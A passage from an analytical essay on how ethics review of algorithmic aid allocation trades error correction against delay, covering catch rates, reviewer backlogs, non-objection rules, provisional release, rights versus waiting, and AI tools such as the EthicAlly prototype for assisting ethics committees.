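The example counts a day of waiting for all 10,000 households, including those that would receive nothing. If the agency had aid for only 4,000, a day's delay would add at most 4,000 household-days of waiting, and the limit for the whole list would rise to 3.15 days. On the other hand, the example treats every correction as a full gain. When the budget is fixed, a household that gains a place usually takes it from another. If the other household is also hungry, the gain is only the difference between their needs.

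Only days that actually postpone aid should count. Reviewers who finish while staff are still packing the trucks have delayed nobody.

The example also treats every day without aid as equally bad. If harm instead grows with the square of the wait, going 30 days without aid is 900 times as bad as going one day. Everyone could then wait up to 6.1 days for the review, because the long waits that errors cause for a few households would count for more relative to the short wait that the review causes for many. But if the households had already gone ten days without aid when the review began, the limit would fall to 2.8 days.

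The reviewers' catch rate is probably the least certain input, since few agencies have measured it. The next table varies only that rate.

| Share of errors caught | Limit if everyone waits | Limit if only flagged cases wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.86 days | 8.0 days |
| 60% | 1.26 days | 5.9 days |
| 30% | 0.36 days | 2.8 days |
| 18% | None | 1.5 days |
| 10% | Review does net harm | 0.7 days |

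If reviewers catch only 18 per cent of errors, reviewing the whole list has no net benefit, even if it causes no delay, because the mistaken overrides cancel out the corrections. Reviewers who see only the system's own summary could do much worse, because they may reject sound and wrong recommendations at the same rate. If they reject 10 per cent of each, they correct 100 errors but overturn 900 good recommendations, a net loss of 24,000 household-days, not counting any delay.

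### When cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them

A ten-minute review can still delay a case by several days if there are too few reviewers. Suppose 200 flagged cases arrive each day and the reviewers can handle 150. The backlog grows by 50 a day, so after ten days 500 cases are waiting and a new case waits 3.3 days. By day 18 the wait is six days, longer than the 5.9-day delay that the review is worth.

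If no more cases arrive after day ten, the reviewers clear the remaining 500 in another 3.3 days. The queue will have added about 3,300 household-days of waiting across the 2,000 households, well below the gain of 11,820, so a short surge is tolerable. If cases keep arriving at 200 a day, the agency has to hire reviewers or flag fewer cases.

Hiring more reviewers is likely to be the better choice when lives depend on speed. In Diehlmann and colleagues' simulation of a water failure in Berlin, the most expensive delivery plan cost about €1.1 million, while deprivation costs, the monetary value assigned to people's suffering from lack of water, were at least €455 million. Even if the deprivation estimate is several times too high, a few more reviewers would cost little compared with the value of the suffering they could shorten.

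Choosing which cases to review first is also an ethical decision. First come, first served is easy to explain, but it makes a starving family wait behind families with less urgent needs. Putting urgent cases first fits impartiality better, but without a maximum waiting time, less urgent cases may never reach a reviewer if the backlog keeps growing.

Some allocation systems produce plans too quickly for a conventional committee of any size to review each one. Van Steenbergen and colleagues model a warehouse that can send out supplies every six hours as reports arrive from the districts. A 48-hour review would span eight rounds of decisions, so the first plan would be out of date before anyone approved it. Reviewers could instead approve the planning rule and check a sample of its decisions.

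### Ways to shorten the wait

The table compares several devices applied to the same 10,000 households, for an agency whose full review takes five days. The assumptions in the second column are illustrative, and the order of the results depends on them.

| Device | Assumption | Net effect, in household-days |
|---|---|---|
| Review the whole list first | Five-day wait | −37,400 |
| Prior approval of the rule | Errors fall from 10% to 8%, with no wait | +6,000 |
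| Review flagged cases first | Five-day wait | +1,820 |
| Two-day deadline for flagged cases | Hurried reviewers catch 40% of errors | +3,620 |
| One-day non-objection for flagged cases | Members open only half the files | +3,910 |
| Provisional release of all aid | Staff correct errors five days later | +10,500 |

Prior approval is the natural starting point because it does not delay aid. It works best for faults that affect whole groups, such as a formula that penalises large families. But it cannot detect a typing error in one family's record, and it becomes less reliable as conditions change. Bangladesh's flood trigger, for example, needed an end date as well as approval.

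A deadline works only if everyone knows what happens when it passes. If the aid is released by default, reviewers who are short of time may let bad recommendations through, while withholding it by default means that a missed deadline denies people aid without anyone having decided to. Agencies also have to choose when the time limit starts. A two-day limit that begins only once a file is complete, as it does for the vaccine stockpiles, can leave people waiting for weeks while staff assemble the paperwork.

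Under a non-objection rule, a decision goes ahead unless a committee member objects by a deadline. This limits the delay, but a decision can pass because members overlooked it. An agency could record which members opened each file and require at least one to confirm that they had checked it. The rule is unsuitable for decisions that could seriously harm a minority, because a lack of objections is too weak a basis for approving them.

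*Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026), a theoretical paper on health care, argues that better information is valuable only if it changes who gets what. By that reasoning, reviewers should concentrate on households near the cut-off, where a small correction could change the result. But an algorithm can also place a destitute household far above the cut-off, where the software would never flag it. In the example, 300 of the 1,000 errors are outside the flagged group. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of unflagged cases, and people should be able to request a review.

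If an agency's only review procedure is slow, staff may bypass it, as COVAX did for many of its doses. A short review that staff will accept in an emergency can prevent more harm than a thorough one they skip.

### Aid that nobody can take back

Provisional release does best in the table because nobody waits and the corrected households still receive 25 of their 30 days of aid. That result depends on the agency having enough aid left to make the corrections. If it provides daily meals or weekly cash, it can stop the aid given in error and redirect it to the families it missed. If it hands out a single monthly ration, the food is already gone, and correcting 600 wrongful exclusions would take 600 more rations, a reserve equal to 6 per cent of the list. Without that reserve, those families would receive nothing until the next round, even after a successful review.

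The agency could ask people to return aid they received by mistake, but that would often mean demanding money from poor families that have already spent it. Unless someone had lied, accepting the loss would be kinder and probably cheaper.

Other decisions cannot be reversed. A nurse cannot take back a vaccine dose. If an agency gives a list of recipients to a government that is persecuting some of them, a later correction will not make those people safe. In such cases reviewers should examine the decision before it takes effect, even if the delay does harm, because the 30 household-days in the example do not measure what is at stake.

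Waiting can cause permanent harm too. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras distinguish deprivation whose effects disappear when supplies arrive from deprivation that leaves lasting damage, but they model only the first kind because it is simpler. A severely malnourished child may suffer lasting damage. In that case, delay and wrongful exclusion both do irreversible harm, so neither a slow review nor a later correction is acceptable.

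The agency can give every flagged household a temporary ration during the review and decide afterwards who will receive the full month. For the 2,000 flagged households and a five-day review, this would take 10,000 daily rations. Some would go to families that do not qualify, but no one would go hungry because of a delayed review. The method fails when there is no food to spare or when the aid cannot be divided, as with an operation or a tent.

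### Trading rights against days of waiting

Some people will reject the calculation itself. Suppose a formula excludes 100 households because of their ethnicity. Correcting the list would avert 3,000 household-days of deprivation, but delaying everyone's aid by a day to do so would cause 10,000, so the test favours releasing the list uncorrected. An objector can say that impartiality forbids discrimination outright, and that avoiding short delays, however many, should not make it acceptable.

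The objection also applies to deprivation cost. Holguín-Veras and colleagues presented their approach in 2013 as a way to achieve the greatest good for the greatest number, which many philosophers reject as the sole test of justice. In simulations based on the 2011 floods near Rio de Janeiro, Moreno and colleagues found that minimising deprivation costs made the distribution between areas more equal, but Diehlmann and colleagues cite work by Gutjahr and Fischer on the inequities that can result when planners minimise deprivation under a fixed budget. A rising cost curve gives more weight to people who have waited longest, but, like a severity-weighted score for infractions, it sets no fixed limits.

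The reply is that delay also wrongs people. Those 10,000 households have a claim to aid, and an agency that holds back food it could distribute is responsible for the hunger that follows. If some of them are close to death, the delay threatens their most basic right, the right to life. A committee that delays aid to protect one group's rights may violate the rights of another group, which is easier to overlook because nobody decided against its members by name.

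This reply shows that delay matters morally, but not that delay and discrimination are equivalent wrongs. Discrimination treats some people as less important, whereas a one-day delay shared by everyone does not. The calculation therefore seems best suited to choosing between review procedures that all respect certain fixed limits. An agency could ban ethnic criteria during prior review, when enforcing the ban delays nobody. If reviewers discover a breach later, they can often release the aid to everyone else and add the 100 households by hand. They have to choose between delay and discrimination only when one list controls the whole delivery and there is no time to change it. Agencies should decide in advance which breaches justify stopping a delivery in such cases, and for how long.

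### Whether AI could speed up the committees

AI assistance looks most promising before a committee receives the file. When WHO's ethics committee did not immediately approve an Ebola study, the reason was usually a flaw in the paperwork. Software that found these flaws before submission could save a round of correspondence while leaving the decisions to the committee.

*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind. Grohmann heads the research ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research institution. He built the tool for social scientists, many of whom have little access to ethics training or a suitable committee. A researcher enters a proposal, a field and a country, and a language model returns a report within 30 to 60 seconds. The report covers matters such as consent, confidentiality and cultural sensitivity, scores the ethical risk from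 1 to 5 and suggests changes.

That time covers producing the report, not obtaining approval. Grohmann's description of the prototype does not include measurements of whether committees decide faster. Grohmann cites a similar tool for clinical research that measurably helped with preparing submissions, and small trials in which commercial models flagged ethical problems in proposals. The prototype used Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what current systems would miss. But better models do not remove the need to test whether users notice the remaining errors.

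Grohmann opposes replacing human judgement. A model can invent facts or give the same proposal different assessments, and it may be unclear who is responsible if a mistake harms someone. Other researchers have proposed training models on a committee's past decisions. That would make the advice more consistent with the committee's practice, but also reproduce any bias in those decisions. Members might think less carefully if they believed the software had already done the work.

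The backlog example shows how much such reliance could matter. Suppose AI assistance raises the reviewers' capacity from 150 cases a day to 200, which eliminates the queue and saves about 3,300 household-days. If the reviewers also become less attentive and catch 30 per cent of errors instead of 60, the gain from review falls by 6,300 household-days, making the faster process worse overall. For it to be better, the assisted reviewers would have to catch at least 44 per cent of errors.

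An agency could test whether AI assistance helps reviewers catch errors by giving it to only some of them on practice files with known errors. The assistant should also work from different evidence than the allocation algorithm, or it may repeat the algorithm's mistakes and make them look independently confirmed. Confidentiality is harder to protect in aid review than in research planning. Users of EthicAlly must remove personal details before sending a proposal to Anthropic's servers, but a reviewer deciding whether a particular family should receive food aid needs many of those details. An aid agency would probably have to run the model on its own computers or limit it to checking rules and anonymized summaries.
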